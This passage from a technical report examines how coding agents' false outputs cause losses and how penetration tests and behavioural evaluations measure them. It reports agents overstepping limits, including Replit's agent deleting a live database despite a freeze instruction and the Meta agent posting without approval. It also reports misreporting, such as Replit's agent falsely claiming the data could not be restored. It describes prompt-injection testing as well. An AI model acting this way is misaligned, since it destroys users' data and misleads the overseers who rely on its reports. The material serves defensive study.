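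Other features point to older methods. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) adds 83 packages to the list, says they imitated brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, and does not mention hallucination. One of the packages was at version 99.0.0, a number typical of dependency confusion. Misal and Raj also found names that match one company's private packages. Durnas, whose company lists one of the names as a possible slopsquatting case, admits that nobody can prove what the author intended. The link to hallucination is plausible for some of the names but unproven for the campaign. A researcher could test it fairly easily by asking mid-2025 models ordinary programming questions and counting how often these names appear.

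It is also disputed whether the packages were malicious. In March 2026 their author told Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, that they were meant to show companies they were vulnerable and to support bug bounty reports. Koi had written that the code stole passwords and access tokens. Misal and Raj found that it collected email addresses and details of the machine and its build system, but it seemed not to have sent out any actual secrets. They also say that honest research would have needed far less data and would have identified itself as research. The author removed the collecting code from one server that month, but Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* (2026) found 33 more packages, the latest from 26 April, with new collecting code and a comment claiming that they were for security testing. Mend.io reads the comment as an attempt at deniability. The claim is not absurd, however, since OpenSourceMalware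 attributes to bug bounty researchers 25% to 41% of the malicious packages that entered OSV, a public vulnerability database, between October 2024 and January 2025.

The download total doesn't show how many people were affected. It averages about 680 per package, well above the 60 to 100 that Eriksen expects from scanners on the first day, but scanners may download a package again whenever its author publishes a new version. Koi writes that it found victims who had installed the packages on an AI's recommendation, but it names none and does not say how it knows this.

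Two other reports come closer to documenting a deliberate attack. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found malware under at least one package name that current models invent, and OpenSourceMalware cites an npm package with 168,000 downloads as an invented name that someone had weaponized. Neither report identifies a person or company that was harmed because a model supplied the name.

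The opportunity is well documented, but none of these cases has a record linking a model's output to a malicious install and then to a loss. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because few organisations keep such records. A registry's logs can show that a name was requested, but not whether a person or a model chose it. Larson told The Register, in *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025), that counting the installs caused by hallucination is difficult and probably impossible without more transparency. The firm can trace an install more easily than the registry because it can store the agent's output with the installer's log.

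### Route two: the agent acts on its own invention

After each tool call, the surrounding software adds the result to the text the model continues from, which also contains the model's own earlier statements. If the model writes that a folder now exists when the command to create it failed, later steps may assume the folder is there. The error grows with each action that depends on it, even without an attacker.

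The agent can invent a result, as with the folder, or an approval. It can also make a false claim about what its action will affect, as when it calls a live table a test copy. In all of these cases, the command itself may be valid. Because the database doesn't check the agent's reason for deleting a row, the firm has to check that reason separately or limit what the command can do.

In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move the files from one of his experiments into a new folder. By Gupta's account, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. It then moved the files one at a time to a destination that did not exist. Windows treats such a move as a request to rename the file, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. The agent eventually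 reported that it had failed.

The agent invented the result that the folder existed. If it had registered the failure, it would have had no reason to start moving files, so the loss passes the test from the previous section. This account rests on Gupta's own reconstruction. The agent did not list the folder to confirm that it was there, the move commands could overwrite files, and there was no backup. Fixing any one of these gaps would probably have saved the files, and the fixes are ordinary controls that don't require a better model.

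**Replit, July 2025.** This case is better known but harder to classify. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which runs an online programming service. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin published the exchanges as they happened. When he asked why it had deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had panicked after seeing empty query results.

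That explanation is also generated text, and it may have little to do with why the agent ran the command. If the agent wrongly concluded that the database was empty, it made up what its command would affect, and the deletion counts as a failure caused by hallucination. If it had the instruction in its context and acted against it, the agent exceeded its authority, which requires no false statement. The published exchanges do not show which of these happened.

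Other outputs were plainly false. The agent had earlier filled a database with about 4,000 invented people. After the deletion, it wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. If he had believed the report, he might have rebuilt the records by hand or given up on them, so the false report was a risk in itself, separate from the deletion.

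The missing control is easier to identify than the cause. The agent worked directly on the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, which no software enforced. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. Both measures work whether the agent misunderstood the situation or ignored the instruction.

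### Staff who follow wrong advice

A false output can also cause harm when a person with more authority than the agent acts on it. In March 2026 The Information, citing an internal report, described an incident at Meta, which Meta confirmed. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague used an AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer to the forum without asking the colleague first. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours engineers could see company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

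The false output was the agent's technical advice. Meta has not published its wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent invented a setting, misread the system or gave advice that was sound for some other case. The agent changed no permissions itself. Two controls were missing. The colleague did not have to approve the post before it appeared, and one employee could widen access to sensitive data without a check by a second person or an automatic test. As Meta's spokesperson pointed out, a human expert could have given the same bad answer. The second control matters more because it would have worked against bad advice from any source.

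Even if the firm takes away the agent's permissions, it still has to trace what people do with the agent's output. An agent that can only write text may still cause an administrator to make a dangerous change. The agent's log will contain only a helpful-looking paragraph, so the firm also needs to check the administrator's change log.

### Invented vulnerabilities

False security findings cause harm by wasting the time of the people who review them. curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying for vulnerability reports in 2019. In January 2026, project leader Daniel Stenberg announced that the payments would stop at the end of the month. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but the share of reports that were real had fallen from over 15% in earlier years to under 5% in 2025. The number of reports the curl team had to read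 to find one real flaw therefore rose from fewer than seven to more than 20, on average.

Many of the bad reports were fluent, detailed and apparently written by language models. Some described functions that curl does not contain or crashes that nobody could reproduce. Stenberg said he wanted to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. In 2025 he had also praised a batch of findings that a researcher had made with AI tools and then checked. The project lacked a quick way to reject false claims. A sender could produce a report in minutes, while a volunteer might need hours to show that it was wrong.

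Wasted time alone is not a security failure. The false reports would have caused one if they had delayed the repair of a real flaw that somebody then exploited, but Stenberg reported no such case. The documented losses are the reviewers' time and a bounty programme that had found 87 real problems. curl still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.

The firm could create this burden for itself by letting its agent file security tickets. It should require each ticket to include a test that fails on the current code, and have a program run the test before a person reads the ticket. Some real flaws are hard to demonstrate with a failing test, so the rule will exclude a few true findings.

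### Tracing the firm's own agent

The known losses in this section come from route two, and ordinary controls would have prevented or limited most of them, so the firm should deal with the agent's power to delete and overwrite first. It should address invented package names soon after, because a successful attack could expose far more than one database.

Suppose the firm already looks up package names before installation, backs up its database every night, reviews code before release and asks the agent to obtain approval for deletions. For each type of output, the table shows who acts on it and which check is meant to prevent harm.

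| False output | Who acts on it | Possible loss | Existing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name in an install command | The agent's installer | Attacker's code runs with the agent's permissions | Registry lookup, which passes once an attacker has registered the name |
| Package name in a project file | The build server | Attacker's code reaches release keys or the product | Code review, if the reviewer looks up new names |
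| Repository address | The agent, when it clones and runs the project | Theft of passwords or private code | None |
| Command inside a copied skill | Every agent that loads the skill | As for a package, across several teams | None, because the firm reviews code but treats skills as documentation |
| Web address of a service | The agent, when it sends a request | Passwords or customer data go to a stranger | None |
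| "Backup finished" | The agent or a developer, who then deletes the original | Permanent loss of data | Nightly backup, which can be up to a day old |
| "This is a test copy" | The agent, when it clears the table | Live orders disappear and the shop stops | Approval request, which may repeat the false description |
| "The user has approved" | The agent, when it deletes records | Loss of data | The agent's own statement, which is the thing in doubt |
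| Wrong advice on access settings | An administrator | Staff or outsiders see private data | None, if one person can make the change alone |
| "Vulnerability found" | A security engineer | Hours of work, or an outage after a needless repair | Code review, after the hours have gone |
| "No vulnerabilities found" | A release manager | An attacker exploits the flaw later | Code review, if reviewers do not rely on the agent's verdict |

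## What a penetration test finds and what it misses

Several of the false outputs that the firm's agent could produce would reach an installer, a database or an administrator unchecked. Security teams that suspect such gaps often order a penetration test, which is good at finding them but much worse at showing whether, or how often, the agent will produce a false output that causes a loss through one of them.

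### What the test involves

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) predates coding agents by more than a decade. It defines a penetration test as one that imitates real attacks, and it divides the work into four phases.

In the planning phase, the tester and the organisation agree on rules and goals, and management approves them in writing. In the discovery phase, the tester gathers information about the target, scans it for services that respond, and compares the results with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit the likely weaknesses. If a successful attack reveals new targets, the tester returns to discovery. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends with a document that describes each weakness, rates its risk and suggests a fix.

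Scarfone and colleagues list eight categories that cover most of the vulnerabilities testers exploit, including insecure settings, programs that fail to check their input, and wrong file permissions. All eight are defects in software or its configuration.

Suppose the firm hires a tester for two weeks and lets them attack the agent, the machine it runs on, the build server and a copy of the database. PyPI, npm and GitHub are out of scope because they belong to other organisations.

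During discovery, the tester records every tool the agent can call and the account that each tool uses. The tester could ask the agent what it can do, but should check the answer against the agent's configuration, because the agent may describe a tool it doesn't have.

In the attack phase, the tester might hide instructions in a project's files and see whether the agent follows them after cloning the project. If the agent then installs a package the tester chose, the tester's code runs with the agent's permissions and may find a password for the build server. Most penetration tests look for chains like this, because several weaknesses together can give more access than any one alone. Over the two weeks, the tester sends the agent about 300 requests.

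The final report's main findings might be that the agent installs any package it is told to, that its database account can delete live tables, and that nothing stops its machine from sending data to an unknown server. The firm should fix all three. But the report probably won't mention that the agent sometimes invents a package name or reports a backup that never ran.

### No intruder and no control to bypass

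A penetration tester starts from a possible defect and tries to exploit it. When Gemini CLI overwrote Anuraag Gupta's files, there was no intruder, and Windows handled the commands normally. A tester hired to break into Gupta's computer would have had little reason to ask the agent to tidy a folder.

In their guide, Scarfone and colleagues recommend including worst-case scenarios, such as malicious actions by a trusted insider like an administrator. A tester could put the agent in that role and show that it can delete every order in the shop. That is useful, but it does not show whether the agent will delete live orders when a developer asks it to clear test data.

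Another problem is that penetration testers usually measure success by whether they get past a control. If the agent mistakes live orders for test data, it doesn't bypass any control, because it logs in with its own account and runs a command that the account permits. A tester who happened to see this might reasonably report it to the developers as an ordinary bug.

*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that testers should count it as a penetration when they make an AI system act against its operator's objectives, even if they compromise no computing resource. According to the paper, testers lack a clear rule for judging success in such cases. Conventional penetration tests do cover attacks on the ordinary infrastructure that AI products still depend on, such as user identities, cloud services and data stores, and existing frameworks help testers imitate attackers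 and plan their routes.

For the firm, the extended test would cover an attacker who hides text in a file to make the agent clear the live orders table with the agent's own valid account. Slopsquatting hardly needs the extension, because an attacker whose package runs has already compromised a machine in the usual sense. But the extended test still requires an adversary, so it would not count a case where the agent mistakes the live table for a test copy during an ordinary request, even though the firm would lose the same orders.

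### Registries and domains outside the scope

Before a test begins, the parties list the systems the tester may attack. Scarfone and colleagues say that if someone else owns part of the network, that owner must usually consent in writing. They also tell testers to confirm that the organisation controls any public addresses on the list.

These rules protect third parties, but they also prevent testers from testing the weak point in slopsquatting, because the firm cannot authorise an attack through PyPI. If the tester registered an invented name there, strangers might install the package, as they did with Lanyado's empty one. Consent is even harder to get for phantom domains, because an unregistered domain has no owner to give it, and once someone registers the domain, that owner may be the attacker.

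The tester can still identify an exposure by looking up a name on a public registry, as any user can. To test safely whether the agent would install a package under that name, the firm can set up a private registry and publish a harmless package there that only records that it ran. If the agent installs it, an attacker who held the public name could probably have run code in the same way. For a phantom domain, the tester can change the test network's address records to point the domain to a server the tester controls.

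Both methods require the tester to know which names the agent tends to invent. Finding these names takes many ordinary requests, which a tester trying to break in has little reason to send.

### False outputs that look like success

A successful attack usually leaves obvious evidence, such as a file the tester should not have been able to open. But a false "backup finished" message looks the same as a true one, and the only way to tell them apart is to check the backup store.

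Testers often lack the records for such checks. In the external tests that Scarfone and colleagues describe, testers start with little more than a range of network addresses, so that they see what an outsider would. This makes the attack realistic, but the testers can't tell whether a table is live or whether a user approved a deletion.

The lack of ground truth can also produce false alarms. AppSec Labs, a security firm that publishes a catalogue of its AI tests, warns that testers need to know the real data to tell a genuine disclosure from a plausible invention. Suppose the agent makes up a database password when pressed for one. If the tester reports a leak without trying the password, the company being tested may spend a day replacing credentials that nobody has exposed.

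The firm can largely solve this problem by giving the tester its package list, backup logs and approval records. The tester then knows more than an outside attacker would, but that does no harm when the purpose is to check the agent's statements.

### Rare failures

Suppose a failure occurs with probability p on each request, and the requests are independent. The chance that it never appears in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that it appears at least once is

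1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the agent makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 requests (p = 0.001). The chance that the tester's 300 requests reveal it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%, even though developers would encounter it about five times a day after release.

| True failure rate | Failures a day | Seen in 30 trials | Seen in 300 trials | Seen in 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
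| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every two days | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Now suppose the tester looks for the mistake in all 300 requests and never sees it. To find out how high the true rate could still be, work out the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials without a failure, this "rule of three" gives an upper limit of about 1% at 95% confidence, so the firm could still face up to 50 failures a day.

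Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and that rate still allows five failures a day. To show that the failure happens less than once a day, the firm would need about 15,000 clean trials, as many requests as its developers send in three days. A program can run that many tests, but a person could not read that many answers in a two-week engagement.

These figures may understate what a skilled tester can find, because a skilled tester does not choose requests at random. A tester who suspects that the agent invents approvals can concentrate on tasks that need an approval and may see the failure within an hour. The firm would then know that the failure is possible, but it could not infer from the tester's success rate how often the failure occurs in normal work.

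### Repeated prompts count for less

The formula treats each trial as independent, meaning that one result does not help predict the next. Running the same prompt several times breaks this assumption. A wording that tends to make the agent invent a package will probably do so on several repeats. If the wording doesn't have this effect, 100 repeats may all produce no invented packages and add almost nothing to what the first few showed.

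Suppose one prompt in 500 can trigger a failure, and the agent fails on half of its attempts at such a prompt. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the tester runs 300 different prompts once each, the chance of seeing a failure is 26%, as before. If the tester instead runs 30 prompts ten times each, the chance falls to about 6%, the same as for 60 independent trials.

Running the same 30 prompts more times would hardly help. If one of them can trigger the failure, ten runs will reveal it 99.9% of the time, but there is only about a 6% chance that the set contains such a prompt.

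A test can also overestimate the failure rate. If the set does include a triggering prompt, the tester can expect about five failures in 300 runs and may estimate the rate at 1.7%, roughly 17 times the true figure.

Different prompts can also be too similar. A set of 300 requests for a PDF library is a poor sample of the firm's work, even if each is worded differently. Repeating a prompt is even less informative at a low temperature, because the agent tends to give the same answer each time. The rule of three therefore gives a misleadingly low limit if the tester counts every run as a separate trial. It is better to draw varied requests from the developers' real work and to report the number of distinct prompts as well as the number of runs.

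### Changes after the test

Scarfone and colleagues suggest that penetration testing once a year may be enough, because it is expensive and can damage live systems. In that year, the firm's agent would handle about 1.8 million requests. Meanwhile, the provider might replace the model, a developer might edit the agent's standing instructions, or someone might connect a new tool or copy in a skill.

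Ordinary software also changes after a test, but engineers can often tell which parts of a program an update affects, whereas a new model could change the agent's response to any request. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* (2025) lists hallucination and gradual changes in a model's behaviour among the risks that conventional security testing cannot address.

Scarfone and colleagues recommend cheaper checks between penetration tests, such as regular vulnerability scans. A scan can find an outdated web server, but it won't show that a model update made the agent more likely to invent approvals. To detect that, the firm needs to rerun a fixed set of tasks after each change and compare the results.

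### What a good test does find

Penetration testers argue, with good reason, that because the firm can't stop the agent from ever being wrong, it should find out what happens when it is. A good test does that. AppSec Labs says its tests of model output examine the software or person that receives the output rather than the model itself. One test checks whether a system restricts generated code before running it, and which account the code runs under.

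The three findings in the example show how valuable this can be. To test for unrestricted installs, the tester asks the agent to install a harmless, unapproved package. If the installation succeeds, the installer still needs its list of approved packages, which would also block package names that the AI invents.

To test for excess database rights, the tester uses the agent's account to try to delete rows from a copy of the live orders table. If the deletion succeeds, the firm can give the agent an account that can change only test data. Replit's agent was able to delete Jason Lemkin's live database. A penetration test that covered the agent's permissions would very probably have reported that it could do this, whatever made the agent run the command.

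To test for open outbound traffic, the tester has the agent's machine send a marked piece of text to an outside server. Restricting the machine to a list of approved destinations would keep it from sending a password to a phantom domain. It would also make it harder for a malicious package that got past the first control to steal data.

These findings need few statistics because the database account either has the right to delete live orders or it doesn't. One careful attempt at deletion can show whether it does, and another can confirm the repair. If the firm could use only one of the four methods before release, it would have good reason to choose a penetration test focused on the agent's permissions.

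A penetration test would still miss some failures. An agent that clears test tables needs permission to delete data, and it may clear the wrong test table and destroy a colleague's work. It may install an approved package that does not do what the agent claimed. It may also falsely report "no vulnerabilities found", which requires no special permission.

A penetration test can also easily miss weaknesses in procedure. Scarfone and colleagues say that testing is less likely than a review of documents and settings to reveal problems with policy and configuration. In the Meta incident, one employee could expose sensitive data without a second person's approval. A reviewer reading the access rules might have noticed this sooner than a tester trying to break in.

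### Is the disagreement only about the name?

Some penetration testers already test the model's behaviour. *3 Vulnerabilities in Generative AI Systems and How Penetration Testing Can Help* (Rey, 2025) describes how the security company Schellman tests for prompt injection, unsafe handling of output and excessive permissions. In one demonstration, a carefully worded request led a model with broad database access to query other customers' financial transactions. Rey says the team can also test whether someone can coerce a model into giving misleading information, which matters more in some industries than in others.

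AppSec Labs has a test that comes closer to checking for hallucination. The tester lists the decisions that depend on a model's answer and checks whether the system compares the answer with a source of truth. The tester then pushes the model towards a confident wrong answer and follows what the system does with it. AppSec Labs calls this a product-design assessment as much as a security test, because the operator has to explain how it uses the output. On the firm's agent, such a test could reveal that the database accepts the words "the user has approved" as proof of approval.

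OWASP published the first version of its AI testing guide in November 2025. The guide divides its 32 tests among an AI system's application, model, infrastructure and data. They include one test for hallucinations, one for over-reliance on AI and one for the limits on an agent's behaviour. OWASP describes this as testing for trustworthiness because it considers security alone too narrow a goal.

Security companies have begun to fit the OWASP AI Testing Guide into their existing work. Astra's *How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* maps the guide onto the phases of a widely used penetration testing standard and advises testers to examine the distribution of a model's outputs instead of relying on single requests.

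If a penetration tester runs thousands of varied, ordinary requests, checks the answers against reliable records and repeats the exercise after each change, they are effectively doing a behavioural evaluation. This fits NIST's guide, which defines testing in general as comparing actual with expected behaviour under specified conditions. That definition covers counting how often the agent invents a package.

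Penetration testers have also long dealt with unreliable human behaviour through social engineering, in which they try to trick staff into revealing a password or clicking on a dangerous link. Scarfone and colleagues include it among the methods that testers often use. In these tests, however, somebody is still trying to deceive the target.

Sources also disagree about how AI red-teaming relates to conventional security testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) calls it a domain-specific evolution of existing security red-teaming. Others keep the methods separate. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* deals mainly with AI red-teaming for security and leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. In its advice on testing language-model applications, IMDA, a Singapore government agency, relies on benchmark tests and red-teaming, and discusses how much testing different uses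 require. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria, so calling the work red-teaming would not settle what it includes either.

Much of the disagreement is in principle about the name, but in practice it is still partly about method. Rey writes of coercing the model, AppSec Labs pushes it towards an error, and Astra's main examples include data poisoning, prompt injection and attempts to copy a model. All of these begin with somebody trying to make the system fail. The firm could therefore pay for an "AI penetration test" that doesn't test for the agent's mistakes on ordinary requests.

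Once a penetration tester has shown that an attack works, they can write it up and move on to the next weakness, but an evaluator has to continue after the first failure to count how many there are. The firm can find out what it is buying by asking how many ordinary requests the tester will run, how varied they will be, which records the tester will check the answers against, and when the tester will repeat the work. If the supplier can't answer these questions, the firm should expect a test of its controls only and arrange the evaluation separately.

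### Which method suits which finding

| What the firm wants to find out | Best method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent install an unapproved package? | Penetration test | A harmless package on a private registry |
| Can its database account delete live orders? | Penetration test | A copy of the live database |
| Can its machine send data to an unknown server? | Penetration test | A server that the tester controls |
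| Can one administrator expose private data alone? | Penetration test, with a review of access rules | The rules and current permissions |
| How often does the agent invent a package name? | Behavioural evaluation | Many varied requests and a current copy of the registry's list |
| How often does it falsely report a finished backup? | Behavioural evaluation | Backup tasks, some designed to fail, and the backup logs |
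| Did a model update make either failure more common? | Behavioural evaluation before and after the update | The same tasks and scoring rules both times |
| Which situations lead it to invent an approval? | Red-teaming | Freedom to vary the task and a full record of real approvals |
| Can hidden text make it call a live table a test copy? | Red-teaming, or a penetration test that includes prompt injection | A test database and a complete log of the agent's input |
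| Has somebody registered a name that it invented last month? | Monitoring | A stored list of invented names and regular registry lookups |
| Did it act on a false approval today? | Monitoring | Tool-call logs matched with the approval system |

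## Measuring how often the failure happens

The firm's penetration test can show that the agent is able to install any package. Before release, the firm also needs to know how often the agent asks for one that does not exist. A behavioural evaluation can measure this in seven steps:

1. Define the harmful output.
2. Collect realistic requests.
3. Fix the model version and settings.
4. Run the requests, repeating some of them.
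5. Extract the claim or action from each result.
6. Check it against ground truth.
7. Report a rate with an interval that shows its uncertainty.

Package names are a good case to work through because two large studies have measured them with the same requests, about two years apart.

### The 2024 baseline and the 2026 repeat

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) examined 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples produced by 16 of the leading code-writing models of early 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run. All three commercial models were OpenAI's, so their average is weak evidence about other companies' products at the time.

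In April 2026 Aleksandr Churilov, an independent researcher, gave the same requests to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Version 4 of the resulting paper, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (November 2026), reports that 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, depending on the model. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name.

DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in this group, invented 4.8% of its package mentions, about the same as its commercial rivals. Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters. If the firm chose a small model to keep its code on its own machines, it should expect a rate closer to 24.7%.

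### Define the harmful output

"Invented package" could mean a name anywhere in an answer, a name in an install command, or a package that the agent tried to install, and these definitions give very different counts. Only 7% of the output that Spracklen and colleagues collected contained an install command. To get more names, they showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed, then asked which packages the original request needed.

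That imitates what a person using a chat assistant might do next. For the firm's agent, counting attempted installations and new names in project files makes more sense, because that is where software acts on the name.

The tester should write the definition down before seeing any results, to avoid the temptation to drop awkward cases. Churilov recorded a plan before checking any names for version 4, then logged 20 changes to it, 13 of them before the first check. The plan was in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify its date.

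### Collect realistic requests

In both studies, half of the requests came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, Spracklen and colleagues had a model write coding tasks from the descriptions of popular packages. In the 2026 test, the source of the request affected the rate of invented packages more than the choice of model did. Invented packages made up 2.3% to 3.1% of each of the five models' package mentions when the request came from Stack Overflow, and 4.8% to 5.4% when a model had written it.

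Churilov treats the Stack Overflow figures as a lower limit for real use. That may be right, but if the firm's developers ask for more routine things than either set contains, the true rate would be lower.

A small set of requests can be even more misleading. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 coding tasks with seven wordings and ran each combination five times, for 455 answers per model and language. The share of answers with an invented package ranged from 0.22%, a single failure, to 46.15%. The tasks included common jobs, such as parsing XML, but also drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a desktop computer from the 1970s. Such tasks are useful for comparing models, but the firm can learn very little from the percentages about the failure rate in its own traffic.

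Measured rates for the same model can vary widely between studies. Lanyado's earlier test found rates of 22% to 24% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while Spracklen and colleagues found 4% to 6%. Different requests and counting methods could both contribute to such a gap.

The firm should therefore draw its test requests from its own developers' work, for example from a small trial or the logs of an assistant they already use. It should include recent libraries, since Spracklen and colleagues found higher rates for topics that had become popular in the previous year. Using private requests also helps because a public set may end up in the training data of later models and make their rates look too low. Churilov accepts that this could have happened with the 2024 requests.

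### Fix the model and its settings

A measured rate applies only to the model version and settings tested. Spracklen and colleagues found that the OpenAI models invented only slightly more package names as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but many more between 1 and 2. At a temperature of 2, GPT-3.5's rate reached 31.8%. In the 2026 study of eight models, always choosing the most probable token lowered the average Python rate from 24.7% to 19.3%.

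The tester should save the model name returned with every answer, along with the date, temperature and reasoning setting, because these details are easy to get wrong. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper partly attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate to a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. Version 4 withdraws that explanation because the test software had never turned the setting on. DeepSeek's service doesn't let users request a fixed version, and during the test it began returning the name of a different model.

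For an agent, the settings also include its standing instructions, its tools and any access to search. Churilov tested models without tools, so the rates don't cover agents that can look up a package before suggesting it. Models also go out of date quickly. Two months after the test, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Sonnet 5 as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, one of the five models Churilov tested.

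### Repeat some of the requests

To find out whether invented names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

Names in the 43% are the most useful to an attacker, who can find them with very little work. But names in the 39% may still be harmful. A name with a 20% chance of appearing on each attempt will be absent from all ten attempts about 11% of the time. If the firm's developers make the same request every day, a name like that will soon appear again.

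Different models sometimes invent the same names. In 2024, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. In 2026, all five models invented 104 of the same names, so switching providers would not protect the firm from those.

A sensible design is to measure the rate by running many different requests once each, then rerun only the failed requests to see which names recur. The reruns should not count toward the rate, because the tester chose those requests for having failed.

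### Extract the name

Code often doesn't state which packages it needs. For example, a Python program that uses the package beautifulsoup4 imports it as bs4. A tester who looks up import names on PyPI will therefore count some correct code as hallucinated. Modules that come with the language cause a similar problem because they don't need a package on the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, failing to exclude them would have raised the average hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 32.3%.

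The first three versions of Churilov's paper counted import names of real packages as inventions. They also relied on package lists from 2025, which lacked packages that developers had published since then. Version 4 corrects both errors. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it removes 296 of the 1,394 mentions that had counted as invented:

| Reason for removal | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
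| Package already existed when the model named it | 51 |
| Name that the registry would not accept | 44 |
| Status unclear | 11 |
| Different spelling of an existing package | 1 |

Haiku's rate fell from 4.62% to 3.63%, and the other four models' rates also fell by about a fifth. The number of names that all five models invent fell from 127 to 104.

Other errors make the count too low. Churilov's software read only the first package after each Python install command and ignored lists of required packages, so it must have missed some invented names. The firm can avoid many of these errors by taking names from the installer's log, which records exactly which packages the agent requested. If it has to extract names from text, someone should check a random sample of perhaps 100 by hand.

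### Check it against ground truth

A registry changes every day, so the tester must choose the date by which a package had to exist to count as real. Churilov uses the moment the model produced the name. Krishna and colleagues use the date the model's training data ends, and count any package registered later as hallucinated.

Suppose an attacker registered an invented name last month and the agent suggests it today. The name counts as real under Churilov's rule but as invented under the rule that Krishna and colleagues use, which is the result a security team wants. However, their rule also flags a legitimate new package that the agent found through a search. The firm could use the training date to flag names and then have a person review the flagged packages that exist.

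A lookup can also go wrong, because a registry that is briefly unavailable may seem not to have the package. For version 4, Churilov queried each registry in two ways and repeated the queries at least 12 hours later. He counted a name as absent only if all four lookups agreed.

### Report the rate and its interval

The rate per mention is the share of package names that are invented. The rate per generation is the share of answers that contain at least one invented name. Refusals affect the two rates differently.

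Suppose a model answers 100 requests and names 80 packages, four of which are invented and occur in four different answers. Its hallucination rate is 5% per mention and 4% per generation. Now suppose it refuses half of the requests at random. It names 40 packages, two of them invented, so the rate per mention is still 5%, but the rate per generation falls to 2% even though the model is no better at naming packages.

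This happened with GPT-5.4-mini in Churilov's test, where it had the highest rate per mention and the lowest per generation. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out refusals, a category that includes answers without usable code.

| Model | Refusals | Per mention | Per generation | Per generation, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.27% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
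| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.77% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.11% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.97% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.51% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the model might refuse less often in normal use. The firm needs the failure rate per generation to estimate how many requests will go wrong each day, but it should report refusals alongside that rate. A developer who gets a refusal will often rephrase the request, and the next answer may contain an invented name.

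Either rate is an estimate from a sample. Suppose the firm runs 3,000 different requests that need a package and 30 of them lead to an invented name, which is 1%. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured rate, 0.01, n is the number of requests, 3,000, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The first two terms add up to 0.01064, the part after the ± sign is 0.00362, and the divisor is 1.00128. The interval runs from 0.70% to 1.42%. If 1,000 of the firm's daily requests install something, it should expect between 7 and 14 invented names a day.

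A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would do almost as well here, but it is inaccurate when failures are rare. After 300 requests without a failure, it gives an interval of zero to zero, as if the firm had proved that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval runs from zero to 1.3%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the 1% from the rule of three because the rule places the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

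The formula assumes independent trials, so it does not suit repeated requests or several package names from one answer. If the firm includes repeats, it can use a method called the bootstrap. A program draws requests at random from the test set, putting each one back, until it has as many as the original set. Each draw includes all of that request's repeats. The program then calculates the rate for the new set. It repeats the whole process a few thousand times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

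Confidence intervals don't account for mistakes in extracting or checking package names. Claude Haiku 4.5 named about 30,000 packages, so the sampling error in its rate per mention is about plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. The corrections in version 4 changed that rate by a full percentage point. For a large test, spending an afternoon checking the counting would probably improve the estimate more than sending another 10,000 requests.

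### How often someone registers the names

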